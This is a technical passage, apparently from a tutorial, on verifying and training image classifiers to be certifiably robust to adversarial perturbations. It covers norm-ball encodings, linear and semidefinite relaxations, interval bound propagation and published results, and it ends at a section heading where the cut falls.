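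Extra variables avoid the long list. Give each pixel a variable tᵢ that is at least as large as the change, and limit the sum:

tᵢ ≥ δᵢ,  tᵢ ≥ −δᵢ,  t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ ≤ ε.

This takes n extra variables and 2n + 1 inequalities. The encoding is exact, because the first two conditions imply |δᵢ| ≤ tᵢ, so the absolute changes add up to at most ε. Conversely, any point of the ball satisfies the system with tᵢ = |δᵢ|. The number of inequalities is almost the same as for ℓ∞, but none of them is a bound on a single variable.

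A more compact version uses a device that Bhatia's *Tips and tricks* describes for users of the modelling language JuMP. Each change is split into an increase pᵢ and a decrease qᵢ, both at least zero, so that x'ᵢ = xᵢ + pᵢ − qᵢ. The only general constraint is then that all the increases and decreases add up to at most ε. This still doubles the number of input variables, and the pixels are no longer independent, because if one pixel uses the whole allowance, the others cannot change.

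The ℓ2 ball is round, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes it exactly. It requires the quadratic constraint

δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ² ≤ ε².

One could replace an ℓ2 ball with the smallest box that contains it, which is the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius. For CIFAR-10, the corners of this box are 55 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ℓ2 ball. A proof over the box would also hold for the ℓ2 ball, but it would be much harder to obtain.

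| Ball | Extra variables | Constraints for a CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | none | 6,144 bounds |
| ℓ1, original variables only | none | 2³⁰⁷² general constraints |
| ℓ1, with tᵢ | 3,072 | 6,145 general constraints |
| ℓ1, with pᵢ and qᵢ in place of x'ᵢ | 3,072 | 1 general constraint and 6,144 bounds |
| ℓ2 | none | 1 quadratic constraint |

The table leaves out the valid pixel range. Including it would add only bounds for ℓ1 and ℓ2, and no inequalities for ℓ∞.

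These differences affect running time. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) searched for the largest radius at which they could certify MNIST digits against a randomly chosen wrong class. For a two-layer network with 1,024 units per layer, the search used a linear program under ℓ∞ and ℓ1, and took an average of 20.8 and 48.1 seconds per image, respectively. Under ℓ2 it needed a solver for quadratic constraints and took 195 seconds. For a three-layer network, the averages were 52.7 seconds under ℓ∞, 109 under ℓ1 and 714 under ℓ2.

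These figures are only a rough guide to how much time each encoding takes, because every search took up to 15 steps and the radii differed between norms. The ℓ2 time on the smaller network also varied, from 156 seconds for the least likely wrong class to 419 seconds for the runner-up.

The advantage of ℓ∞ disappears when a method doesn't use a solver. Weng and colleagues also developed a faster method, Fast-Lin, which bounds the network by linear functions of the input and applies the closed formula for their worst case under each norm. On the two-layer network, it took 156 milliseconds under ℓ∞, 139 under ℓ1 and 128 under ℓ2. The box therefore helps methods that rely on linear programming much more than those that need only the worst case of a linear function.

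### Minimising the distance itself

So far ε has been fixed. One can instead ask for the smallest ℓ∞ change that makes the network answer wrongly. This takes one extra variable t in place of ε:

minimise t subject to
x'ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ t and xᵢ − x'ᵢ ≤ t for every i,
0 ≤ x'ᵢ ≤ 1 for every i,
and the network misclassifies x'.

The 2n inequalities require t to be at least as large as every change, so minimising t makes it equal to the largest one. Tjeng and colleagues use this encoding. For the ℓ1 distance they minimise the sum of the variables tᵢ, and for ℓ2 the sum of the squared changes, which makes the objective quadratic. None of the three encodings adds integer variables, which make problems hard to solve.

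Bhatia warns that such encodings of an absolute value fail when the aim is to maximise it. The inequalities only stop t from being too small, so a solver maximising t could increase it forever without changing the image. Searching outside the ball is harder for a related reason. An image is outside if at least one pixel has changed by more than ε, so only one of 2n inequalities has to hold. Linear constraints that must all hold together can't express this choice, so the solver would need extra yes-or-no variables.

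Making the radius a variable also has two drawbacks. Each inequality now contains both x'ᵢ and t, so the 2n bounds become 2n general constraints. More seriously, the solver no longer starts with bounds that keep each pixel close to its original value, so it cannot compute narrow ranges for the ReLUs.

An experiment by Tjeng and colleagues on an MNIST network at radius 0.1 suggests that calculating those ranges only for images in the ball makes verification much faster. With this approach, their usual one, checking a digit took 3.5 seconds on average. When they calculated the ranges for all valid images and added the ball's inequalities afterwards, the average rose to 58 seconds, even though the set of allowed images was the same.

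Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, ran into similar trouble with ℓ1 distances. They gave a solver one hour per problem on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 50 units. With the radius fixed at 5, the standard formulation solved all 100 problems. When the solver had to minimise the distance, it solved 52. The two sets of problems used different wrong classes, so the comparison is not exact, but Tsay and colleagues likewise blame the lack of limits on the input. (A total change of 5 sounds large, but over 784 pixels it averages only about 0.006 each.)

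There are two ways to keep the limits. An attack can supply an adversarial example, and the solver can restrict its search to a ball whose radius is the distance to that example, since the nearest one can't be farther away. Or the verifier can find the distance to the nearest adversarial example by binary search, solving a problem with a fixed radius at each step. The Reluplex experiments mentioned in the previous section used both methods.

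### How the norm affected the Reluplex searches

Carlini and colleagues took ten MNIST digits and, for each digit and each of its nine wrong classes, looked for the smallest change that would produce that class. This made 90 searches for each combination of network and norm. Each search started with a lower limit of zero and an upper limit equal to the distance from the digit to an adversarial example found by an attack. Reluplex checked whether an adversarial example existed within the distance halfway between the limits. If one did, the upper limit came down to that distance; otherwise, the lower limit went up to it. The search ended when the limits were less than 0.001 apart.

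Under ℓ∞, only the numbers in the pixel bounds changed from one check to the next. The ℓ1 checks also contained 784 extra ReLUs, more than seven times as many as the network itself had. These came from the formula |v| = ReLU(2v) − v, which gives 6 − 3 = 3 for v = 3 and 0 + 3 = 3 for v = −3.

The last column below gives the number of halvings needed to get from the average starting distance to 0.001.

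| Network | Norm | Searches finished | Average starting distance | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.063 | 6 |
| Ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 7.55 | 13 |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.219 | 8 |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 8.19 | 13 |

The experiment does not separate the effect of the extra ReLUs from that of the larger starting distances, and neither is purely a property of the norm. All the searches used a precision of 0.001, although ℓ1 distances are much larger because they sum over many pixels. On the ordinary network, 0.001 is 1.6% of the average starting distance under ℓ∞ but only 0.013% under ℓ1. If the ℓ1 searches had stopped at 1.6%, they would also have needed about six halvings.

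The extra ReLUs allowed Reluplex's code to be used unchanged, but they look avoidable too. They force the solver to compute each absolute value exactly, while an upper limit on the total change needs only the variables tᵢ and linear inequalities. The gap between 38 and 6 finished searches therefore overstates how much harder the ℓ1 norm has to be, though the running times of Weng and colleagues still favour ℓ∞.

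More than twice as many searches finished on the adversarially trained network as on the other, even though adversarial training raised the average ℓ∞ starting distance from 0.063 to 0.219, which should have slowed them. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the adversarially trained network made less use of its ReLUs, but they found no significant difference in how many switched on or off between each digit and its adversarial example, and they left the question open. Tjeng and colleagues later found that solving times depend strongly on the number of unstable ReLUs. This count covers the whole ball, not just two points in it, and may explain why more searches finished.

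In the ℓ∞ searches that finished, the exact smallest change was on average about 12% smaller than the one the attack had found on both networks, and in many cases it was 30% or 40% smaller. In 7 of the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, the nearest adversarial example was closer after adversarial training than before.

### The two-pixel example

A network with two pixels and two ReLUs is small enough to analyse by hand. Let the image be x = (0.5, 0.5) and the radius ε = 0.1, and write z₁ and z₂ for the two pixel values of the altered image. The hidden layer computes

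h₁ = z₁ − z₂ and h₂ = z₁ + z₂ − 1,

and the margin between the true class and the only other class is

margin = 0.35 − ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂).

On the unaltered image, h₁ and h₂ are both zero, so the margin is 0.35 and the network is correct. Each ReLU can only lower the margin, and the network is robust if the margin stays positive throughout the ball. The ball consists of all points that satisfy four inequalities:

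z₁ ≤ 0.6,  z₁ ≥ 0.4,
z₂ ≤ 0.6,  z₂ ≥ 0.4.

The limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values change nothing here, since the whole square lies between them.

The difference h₁ is largest when z₁ is as large and z₂ as small as possible, which gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Swapping the two values gives the minimum, −0.2. The sum in h₂ is largest when both pixels are at 0.6, which gives 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and smallest when both are at 0.4, which gives 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. Hence

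−0.2 ≤ h₁ ≤ 0.2 and −0.2 ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.2.

The formula w·x + b ± ε‖w‖₁ gives the same result, because both hidden units are zero at x and each has weights with absolute values that sum to 2. Both ranges contain negative and positive values, so both ReLUs are unstable. Each range is exact, but the two maxima occur at different corners of the square. At (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 0.2 and h₂ is 0, while at (0.6, 0.6), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 0.2.

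## Training against a linear or semidefinite relaxation

In the two-pixel example, the ball's inequalities and the formulas for h₁ and h₂ are all linear, so only the two ReLUs keep the problem from being a linear program. Wong and Kolter replaced every unstable ReLU with three linear inequalities. Solving the resulting program for every image during training would take far too long, so they derived a weaker bound that needs only one backward pass through the network. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) independently trained networks against a semidefinite relaxation, in which the ball appears as a penalty on the gradient.

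### Replacing a ReLU by a triangle

Let h be the input to a ReLU and a its output (ẑ and z in the notation of the first section), and suppose that l ≤ h ≤ u for every image in the ball. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on and satisfies the linear equation a = h. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and satisfies the linear equation a = 0.

For an unstable ReLU, with l below zero and u above, the graph is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains this line is the triangle with those three corners:

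a ≥ 0,  a ≥ h,  (u − l)a − uh ≤ −ul.

Dividing the third inequality by u − l gives a ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), so a lies on or below the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Wong and Kolter acknowledge that Rüdiger Ehlers had already used this triangle in 2017 as one step in an exact solver.

The error is largest at h = 0, where a real ReLU returns 0 but the triangle allows any output up to −ul/(u − l). With u = 0.2, this upper limit is 0.1 when l = −0.2 and 0.018 when l = −0.02. The relaxation is therefore accurate when few ReLUs are unstable and their ranges extend only slightly past zero on one side.

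### The linear program

Take a network with one hidden layer, with first-layer weights W and constants b. The margin is a linear function of the ReLU outputs, p·a + q, where p and q are the differences between the true class's output weights and constant and those of the wrong class. In the two-pixel example, p = (−1, −1) and q = 0.35. The full program is

minimise p·a + q subject to
x' ≤ x + ε and x' ≥ x − ε,
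h = Wx' + b,
a = h for every ReLU that is always on,
a = 0 for every ReLU that is always off,
a ≥ 0, a ≥ h and (u − l)a − uh ≤ −ul for every unstable ReLU.

The inequalities apply to each entry separately. A deeper network repeats everything below the ball's inequalities for each hidden layer.

Running any image in the ball through the network gives values of x', h and a that satisfy every constraint, because each point on a ReLU's graph lies in its triangle. The program's minimum is therefore a valid lower bound on the smallest margin in the ball. It may be lower than that margin, because the triangles also allow combinations that no image produces. Each wrong class needs its own program.

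In the two-pixel example, both ReLUs have l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so the third inequality becomes a ≤ 0.5h + 0.1. Adding the two versions gives

a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.5(h₁ + h₂) + 0.2 = 0.5(2z₁ − 1) + 0.2 = z₁ − 0.3 ≤ 0.3.

The margin is therefore at least 0.35 − 0.3 = 0.05, and the image is certified. The program attains this value at z₁ = 0.6, for instance at the image (0.6, 0.5), where both ReLUs receive 0.1. The triangles allow each ReLU to return 0.15, but real ReLUs return 0.1, so the network's margin at that image is 0.15.

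### Where the ball goes in the dual

That calculation needed no solver. It added three inequalities, two from the triangles and one from the ball, in proportions that made the variables cancel. The same method works for any linear program. Each inequality gets a multiplier of at least zero, and each equation gets a multiplier of either sign. If the variables cancel in the weighted sum, the constant that remains is a lower bound on the minimum. Such a set of multipliers is called feasible, and finding the feasible set with the highest bound is the dual linear program. The best multipliers give a bound equal to the minimum of the original program, but any feasible set is enough for a certificate if its bound is above zero.

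The ball contributes two multipliers per pixel, ξ⁺ᵢ for x'ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε and ξ⁻ᵢ for x'ᵢ ≥ xᵢ − ε. Let ν hold the multipliers of the equations h = Wx' + b, and write ν̂₁ = Wᵀν, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged. The terms that involve pixel i are then

−ν̂₁ᵢx'ᵢ + ξ⁺ᵢ(x'ᵢ − xᵢ − ε) + ξ⁻ᵢ(−x'ᵢ + xᵢ − ε).

For x'ᵢ to cancel, ξ⁺ᵢ − ξ⁻ᵢ must equal ν̂₁ᵢ, which leaves

−xᵢν̂₁ᵢ − ε(ξ⁺ᵢ + ξ⁻ᵢ).

Only the difference between the two multipliers is fixed, and a larger sum makes the bound worse. If ν̂₁ᵢ is 3, for example, the multipliers 3 and 0 are better than 5 and 2. At best one of them is zero and their sum is |ν̂₁ᵢ|. Adding up all the pixels gives

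−x·ν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁.

The single term −ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ replaces all 2n inequalities of the ball. The whole expression is the minimum of the linear function −ν̂₁·x' over the ball, by the same formula that gave the fast gradient sign method.

Using a different norm therefore changes very little. Wong and Kolter note that one only has to replace ‖ν̂₁‖₁ with the dual norm, which is ‖ν̂₁‖₂ for an ℓ2 ball and the largest absolute entry of ν̂₁ for an ℓ1 ball. The same replacement applies when computing l and u.

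### A bound from one backward pass

The other multipliers follow from simple rules. Let ν̂₂ = −p, so that a positive entry belongs to a ReLU whose output lowers the margin. The corresponding entry of ν is then

- 0 if the ReLU is always off,
- ν̂₂ if it is always on,
- ν̂₂ · u/(u − l) if it is unstable and ν̂₂ is positive,
- ν̂₂ · α, for any α between 0 and 1, if it is unstable and ν̂₂ is negative.

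The worst output is the highest one the triangle allows if ν̂₂ is positive, and the lowest if ν̂₂ is negative. The highest output lies on the upper edge, which has slope u/(u − l). The lower edges lie along a = 0 and a = h. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound because the line a = αh stays on or below these edges.

The bound itself is

J = q − ν·b − x·ν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ l · max(ν, 0),

with the sum over the unstable ReLUs. Each further layer adds another term like −ν·b and more unstable ReLUs to the sum.

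These steps are almost the same as backpropagation, which also starts at the output, multiplies by each transposed weight matrix in turn and scales every entry by the slope of its ReLU. The difference is that an unstable ReLU here gets a slope between 0 and 1 instead of exactly 0 or 1. Wong and Kolter call this backward computation the dual network. Because any allowed α gives a valid bound, they set α = u/(u − l) for every unstable ReLU instead of searching for the best value. The backward pass is then linear, and standard deep-learning software can run it without a solver.

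In the two-pixel example, ν̂₂ is (1, 1) and both slopes are 0.5, so ν = (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying by Wᵀ gives ν̂₁ = (0.5 + 0.5, −0.5 + 0.5) = (1, 0). The terms of J, in order, are

J = 0.35 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.05,

the same value as the linear program. The ball costs 0.1 and the two triangles cost 0.2. The vector ν̂₁ = (1, 0) also shows which of the ball's inequalities the proof uses: z₁ ≤ 0.6 once, and the other three only indirectly, through l and u. The two bounds agree because both ReLUs lower the margin, so α plays no part. In general, fixing α makes J somewhat lower than the program's minimum.

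All of this requires lower and upper bounds, l and u, on the input to each ReLU. For the first layer, w·x + b ± ε‖w‖₁ gives them exactly. For a ReLU in a later layer, Wong and Kolter treat its input as the output of a shorter network and apply the same dual formula twice, once for l and once for u. They work through the network layer by layer, since each layer's bounds depend on those before it. Computing these bounds takes most of the computing time, because the method must pass a separate vector through the network for every input coordinate and every unstable ReLU.

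Other research groups arrived at much the same calculation. According to Locus Lab's tutorial, this method is virtually identical to several others that carry bounds forward through the network, including Fast-Lin from the previous section.

### Training on the bound

To train with J, Wong and Kolter compute it for every wrong class and put the results into the cross-entropy formula in place of the margins. Since l and u are also differentiable functions of the weights, gradient descent can improve the bound both by shrinking ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ and by making ReLUs stable.

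In the tutorial's twelve-point experiment, the linear program certified eight points on the ordinarily trained network and missed a safe one because of the triangles. Locus Lab then trained a network of the same design on J, with the same radius of 0.08. The number of points without a certificate fell from seven at the start to two after 2,000 steps and none after 3,500. J can never be higher than the minimum of the linear program, so the improvement came entirely from the change in the network.

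For MNIST, Wong and Kolter used a network with two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 units. The table shows their results on MNIST and three other datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), HAR (recordings of human movement) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The last column gives the share of test inputs without a certificate.

| Dataset | Radius | Training | Clean error | Error under PGD | Certified error bound |
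|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | On the bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | Ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | On the bound | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | Ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR | 0.05 | On the bound | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | Ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
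| SVHN | 0.01 | On the bound | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The true worst-case error of the certified MNIST network is between 4.11% and 5.82%, an interval that exact verification can narrow. The interval for the ordinary network is 81.68% to 100%. On Fashion-MNIST, certified training more than doubled the clean error.

Wong and Kolter also computed the largest radius at which they could certify each MNIST digit. For correctly classified digits, it was about 0.007 after ordinary training and about 0.1, the training radius, after training on the bound. Few ReLUs in the certified network were unstable. On average, more than half of those in the first layer and about 90% of those in the third were off throughout the ball. Many convolutional filters had mostly zero weights, and some were entirely zero, which Wong and Kolter attribute to the ℓ1 term. Sparse weights and inactive ReLUs make the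 bound tight but leave much of the network unused.

The MNIST network took about five hours to train for 100 passes through the data on one graphics processor, using between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Some runs also failed to learn at a radius of 0.1. Starting the radius at 0.05 and raising it steadily over the first half of training fixed every such case that Wong and Kolter observed.

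### Scaling up with random projections

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, reduced this computation. Most terms of the bound require passing only one vector through the dual network, but computing the ℓ1 norm ‖ν̂₁‖₁ exactly for every hidden unit requires all the entries of every ν̂₁, so the computation can grow with the square of the number of hidden units.

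Their solution is to estimate the norm with random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If R₁, …, Rₙ are independent Cauchy numbers, then

ν₁R₁ + ν₂R₂ + … + νₙRₙ

has the same distribution as a single Cauchy number multiplied by |ν₁| + |ν₂| + … + |νₙ|. The absolute value of a single Cauchy number has a median of 1. Repeating the draw and taking the median absolute value of the sum therefore gives an estimate of ‖ν‖₁. For ν = (3, −4), the sums would have a median absolute value of about 7. Because the dual network is linear, the software can send a few random vectors through it in place of one vector per pixel. The sum over unstable ReLUs yields to the same trick, since max(v, 0) = (|v| + v)/2.

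Ten random vectors were enough to train the MNIST network to a similar test error. Training took less than a minute per pass through the data and used under 700 megabytes of memory. In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at about 50,000 hidden units, while the estimate handled 4.2 million in just under a second.

An estimate can be too low, which would make a certificate based on it invalid. Wong and colleagues therefore use the estimates only in training and compute the exact bound at test time, when the software no longer has to store gradients. For networks too large for the exact bound, they also describe a certificate that holds with high probability. For the 2017 MNIST network, 99% confidence would require ten batches of 200 random vectors and inflating each estimated norm by about 28%.

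They also extended the dual network to other kinds of layers and to skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers. This let them train a residual network with 107,496 hidden units on CIFAR-10. Each pass through the data took 28 minutes, so all 60 took about 28 hours.

| Dataset | Radius | Network | Clean error | Certified error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2017 design, exact bound in training | 1.26% | 4.48% |
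| MNIST | 0.1 | 2017 design, 50 random vectors | 1.37% | 4.99% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Larger network | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Residual network | 31.72% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Larger network | 80.56% | 83.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Residual network | 71.33% | 78.22% |

With the exact bound, new training settings alone lowered the certified error of the 2017 design from 5.82% to 4.48%. On CIFAR-10, the previous best bound at a radius of 2/255 had been 80%. At 8/255, the residual network classified fewer than 30% of unaltered images correctly, and the larger convolutional network did worse than a small one, whose bound was 79.25%. Wong and colleagues explain that the term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ penalizes the weights and sets many of them to zero, even in a large network.

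To use more capacity, they trained cascades. Each network in a cascade trains only on the images the earlier ones could not certify, and at test time the first network that can certify its own prediction gives the answer. Their headline results, 3.1% on MNIST and 36.4% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, come from cascades.

These two figures give a weaker guarantee than they appear to, because the cascade's prediction can change within ε of a certified image. Suppose the first network certifies an image x, so its prediction is the same everywhere in the ball around x. If an attacker submits some x' from that ball, the cascade checks whether the first network can certify the ball around x', which extends up to 2ε from x. If it can't, a later network takes over and may certify a different class. The single-network figures in the table do not have this problem.

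The same paper also tests ℓ2 balls, replacing the ℓ1 norm in the bound with the ℓ2 norm and the Cauchy random numbers with normally distributed ones. On CIFAR-10, the residual network had a certified error of 48.04% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, which the team chose to give the ℓ2 ball roughly the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. Their conversion formula gives 36/255 for 1,024 pixels, but it would give about 63/255 for all 3,072 colour values, so the ℓ2 test was easier than the comparison suggests.

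### The semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan and colleagues start from the gradient of the margin. Since this can be small at x and large nearby, they take the largest gradient anywhere in the ball. On the straight line from x to x', no pixel changes by more than ε, so

m(x') ≥ m(x) − ε · max ‖∇m‖₁,

where m is the margin and the maximum is over the whole ball. As in the linear program's dual, the ball has become ε times an ℓ1 norm.

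For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient has a simple form. Let sⱼ be 1 if ReLU j is on and 0 if it is off. Each ReLU that is on contributes its row of W, multiplied by its output weight pⱼ, so

∇m = Wᵀ(p₁s₁, p₂s₂, …).

Finding the patterns of s that occur in the ball is the hard part of exact verification, so the method lets every sⱼ take any value from 0 to 1, whatever the image. It also writes the norm with one sign variable tᵢ per pixel, using the fact that ‖g‖₁ is the largest value of t·g when every tᵢ lies between −1 and 1. The task is now to maximise

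t·Wᵀ(p₁s₁, p₂s₂, …) over all s and t.

Each term multiplies two unknowns, so this is not a linear program. It resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a good approximation to MAXCUT in 1995, and Raghunathan and colleagues adapt their method.

They first rescale s to run from −1 to 1, then stack the number 1, t and s into one vector y. The objective becomes a weighted sum of products yᵢyⱼ, with the weights in a matrix M. The table of all these products, P = yyᵀ, has no negative eigenvalues, and its diagonal entries are at most 1. The relaxation keeps these two properties and drops the requirement that P come from a single vector y:

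maximise ¼⟨M, P⟩ subject to P having no negative eigenvalues and diagonal entries of at most 1,

where ⟨M, P⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. This is a semidefinite program, which solvers can handle, though slowly for large matrices. In effect, it replaces each number between −1 and 1 by a vector of length at most 1, and each product of numbers by a dot product.

The dual again removes the need for a solver in training. For any vector c,

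⟨M, P⟩ ≤ D · λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(cᵢ, 0),

where D is the number of rows of M, diag(c) is the matrix with c on its diagonal, and λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if all are negative. To see why, split M into M − diag(c) and diag(c). The diagonal entries of P add up to at most D, which limits the contribution of M − diag(c) to D times its largest eigenvalue. The contribution of diag(c) is at most the sum of the positive entries of c. Training adjusts c along with the weights, and whatever c it reaches gives a valid bound. Each step requires the top eigenvector of a matrix for every pair of classes, 45 in all, and the team saved time by updating only nine pairs per step.

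In the two-pixel example, the gradient is −(s₁ + s₂, s₂ − s₁), and its ℓ1 norm is twice the larger of s₁ and s₂, so at most 2. The semidefinite program gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41, because vectors pointing in different directions can make s₁ + s₂ and s₂ − s₁ large at the same time. The resulting bound on the margin is

0.35 − 0.1 × 2.41 = 0.109.

This certifies the image with a larger bound than the linear program's 0.05. But M depends only on the weights, so the method subtracts the same amount for every image. At the image (0.2, 0.5), both ReLUs are off throughout the ball, so the margin is constant at 0.35. The linear program finds this value exactly, whereas the semidefinite bound is still 0.109. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that neither relaxation is always tighter than the other.

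On MNIST, their network with 500 hidden units had a clean error of 4.2% and a certified error bound of 35% at radius 0.1. Wong and Kolter's 5.82% comes from a deeper convolutional network, to which this semidefinite method does not apply. For a fairer comparison, Wong and Kolter supplied a network with the same 500-unit design, trained on their linear bound.

| Network trained on | Error under PGD | Semidefinite bound | Linear bound |
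|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

On equal terms, the linear method's certified error is 9 points lower, not 29. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that their version has the higher clean error. Each bound is nearly useless on the network trained with the other bound, even though both networks resist PGD reasonably well. A large certified error can therefore result from a bound that does not suit the network, even if the network is not easy to attack.

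Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang address this weakness in a second paper, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018). They relax the ReLUs themselves, in networks of any depth, and obtain useful guarantees for three networks that were not trained on the new bound. According to Locus Lab, this relaxation is unsuitable for training. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020), Zhang proved that, for a restricted form of the attack problem and under mild assumptions, this relaxation is exact for networks with one hidden layer. Zhang also explained why it is usually not exact for networks with several.

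### How the results compare with those of 2026

Later methods have outperformed both sets of results. The table compares the best single networks from the 2018 scaling work with those in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, which combines interval bounds with adversarial training.

| Dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy, 2018 | Clean accuracy, 2026 | Certified accuracy, 2018 | Certified accuracy, 2026 |
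|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.9% | 99.3% | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 68.3% | 79.2% | 53.9% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 28.7% | 53.7% | 21.8% | 35.8% |

Part of the gain in certified accuracy comes from verification, because the 2026 figures use a complete verifier while the 2018 figures use only the training bound. Verification cannot explain the 25-point gain in clean accuracy at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues also find that the leading methods now train on interval bounds, even though these are looser than the triangle relaxation.

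## Training with interval bounds

The bounds of the previous section track how hidden units depend on one another, which takes a lot of computation. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a cruder method that records only a lowest and a highest value for each unit. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained networks on these bounds and certified more images than the linear relaxation did at most radii. Most of the leading methods since build on IBP.

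### Sending a box through the network

The ℓ∞ ball is already a box, with the image as its centre and ε as its half-width in every coordinate. A linear layer turns a box with centre c and half-widths r into one with

centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it is enough to apply it to both ends of each interval:

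[l, u] becomes [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)].

Repeating the two steps up to the output takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

In the first layer, each entry of |W|r is ε‖w‖₁, which is exact for each unit because the pixels vary independently. The inputs to later layers are hidden units that depend on the same pixels, so usually no single image takes all of them to their worst values. Interval bounds don't account for this dependence. In the two-pixel example, h₁ + h₂ equals 2z₁ − 1, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2, but adding the two intervals gives −0.4 to 0.4, even though no ReLU is involved.

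For the margin, the ReLUs turn each hidden unit's interval, −0.2 to 0.2, into 0 to 0.2. The interval bound is therefore

0.35 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.05,

so there is no certificate, whereas the linear program gave 0.05. For both ReLUs to return 0.2, the image would have to be (0.7, 0.5), which is outside the ball. For a general radius ε, the interval bound is 0.35 − 4ε and the linear program's is 0.35 − 3ε. Intervals therefore certify the image for radii below 0.0875, and the linear program for radii below about 0.117.

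Gowal and colleagues tighten the bound on the margin between the true class and a wrong class by subtracting the two rows of output weights first and then bounding the difference, as in the two-pixel calculation. Suppose the true class scores a and the wrong class scores a − 0.1, with a between 0 and 1. The margin is always 0.1, but bounding the scores separately only guarantees a margin of at least 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. For a small MNIST network at radius 0.4, subtracting first lowered the median certified error from 25.67% to 24.94%, but larger networks gained almost nothing.

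### A loose bound that trains well

Wong and Kolter had considered layer-by-layer interval bounds but rejected them as essentially vacuous. They tested a network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units and random weights, using a ball of radius 0.05. Over this ball, the first output ranges from 1.81 to 1.85. Their linear relaxation followed the true range closely, but intervals gave −11.68 to 13.47, about 600 times as wide as the true range.

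Gowal and colleagues trained on them anyway, with the loss

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (certified loss),

where the certified loss is the cross-entropy computed from the interval bounds. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls during training, usually to 0.5. The radius starts at zero, where the two losses are equal, and rises gradually to its final value. On CIFAR-10, the rise took half of the 100,000 training steps.

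The gradual increase is essential. On MNIST with a final radius of 0.4, no network trained at the full radius from the start exceeded 11.35% accuracy, the score for labelling every digit "one". This is partly because boxes grow quickly. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear and convolutional layers widen a box by a factor of 10 to 100. At the full radius, an untrained network's certified loss therefore depends far more on the width of the intervals than on the image.

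The table compares the resulting networks with ones that Gowal and colleagues trained with the linear bound of Wong, Metzen and colleagues. An exact solver with a time limit checked both sets of networks, so the differences come from training.

| Dataset | Radius | Clean error, linear bound | Certified error, linear bound | Clean error, intervals | Certified error, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
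| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.08% | 3.01% | 1.06% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 13.52% | 26.92% | 1.66% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 36.01% | 49.96% | 29.84% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 71.03% | 79.21% | 50.51% | 67.96% |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked Gowal's team about the last figure and report in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that the network was trained partly with adversarial training, through an additional PGD loss. Without that loss, the certified error was 72.91%, still well below 79.21%. At 2/255, the linear method's best published result, 46.11%, was still better.

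### Why a looser bound can do better

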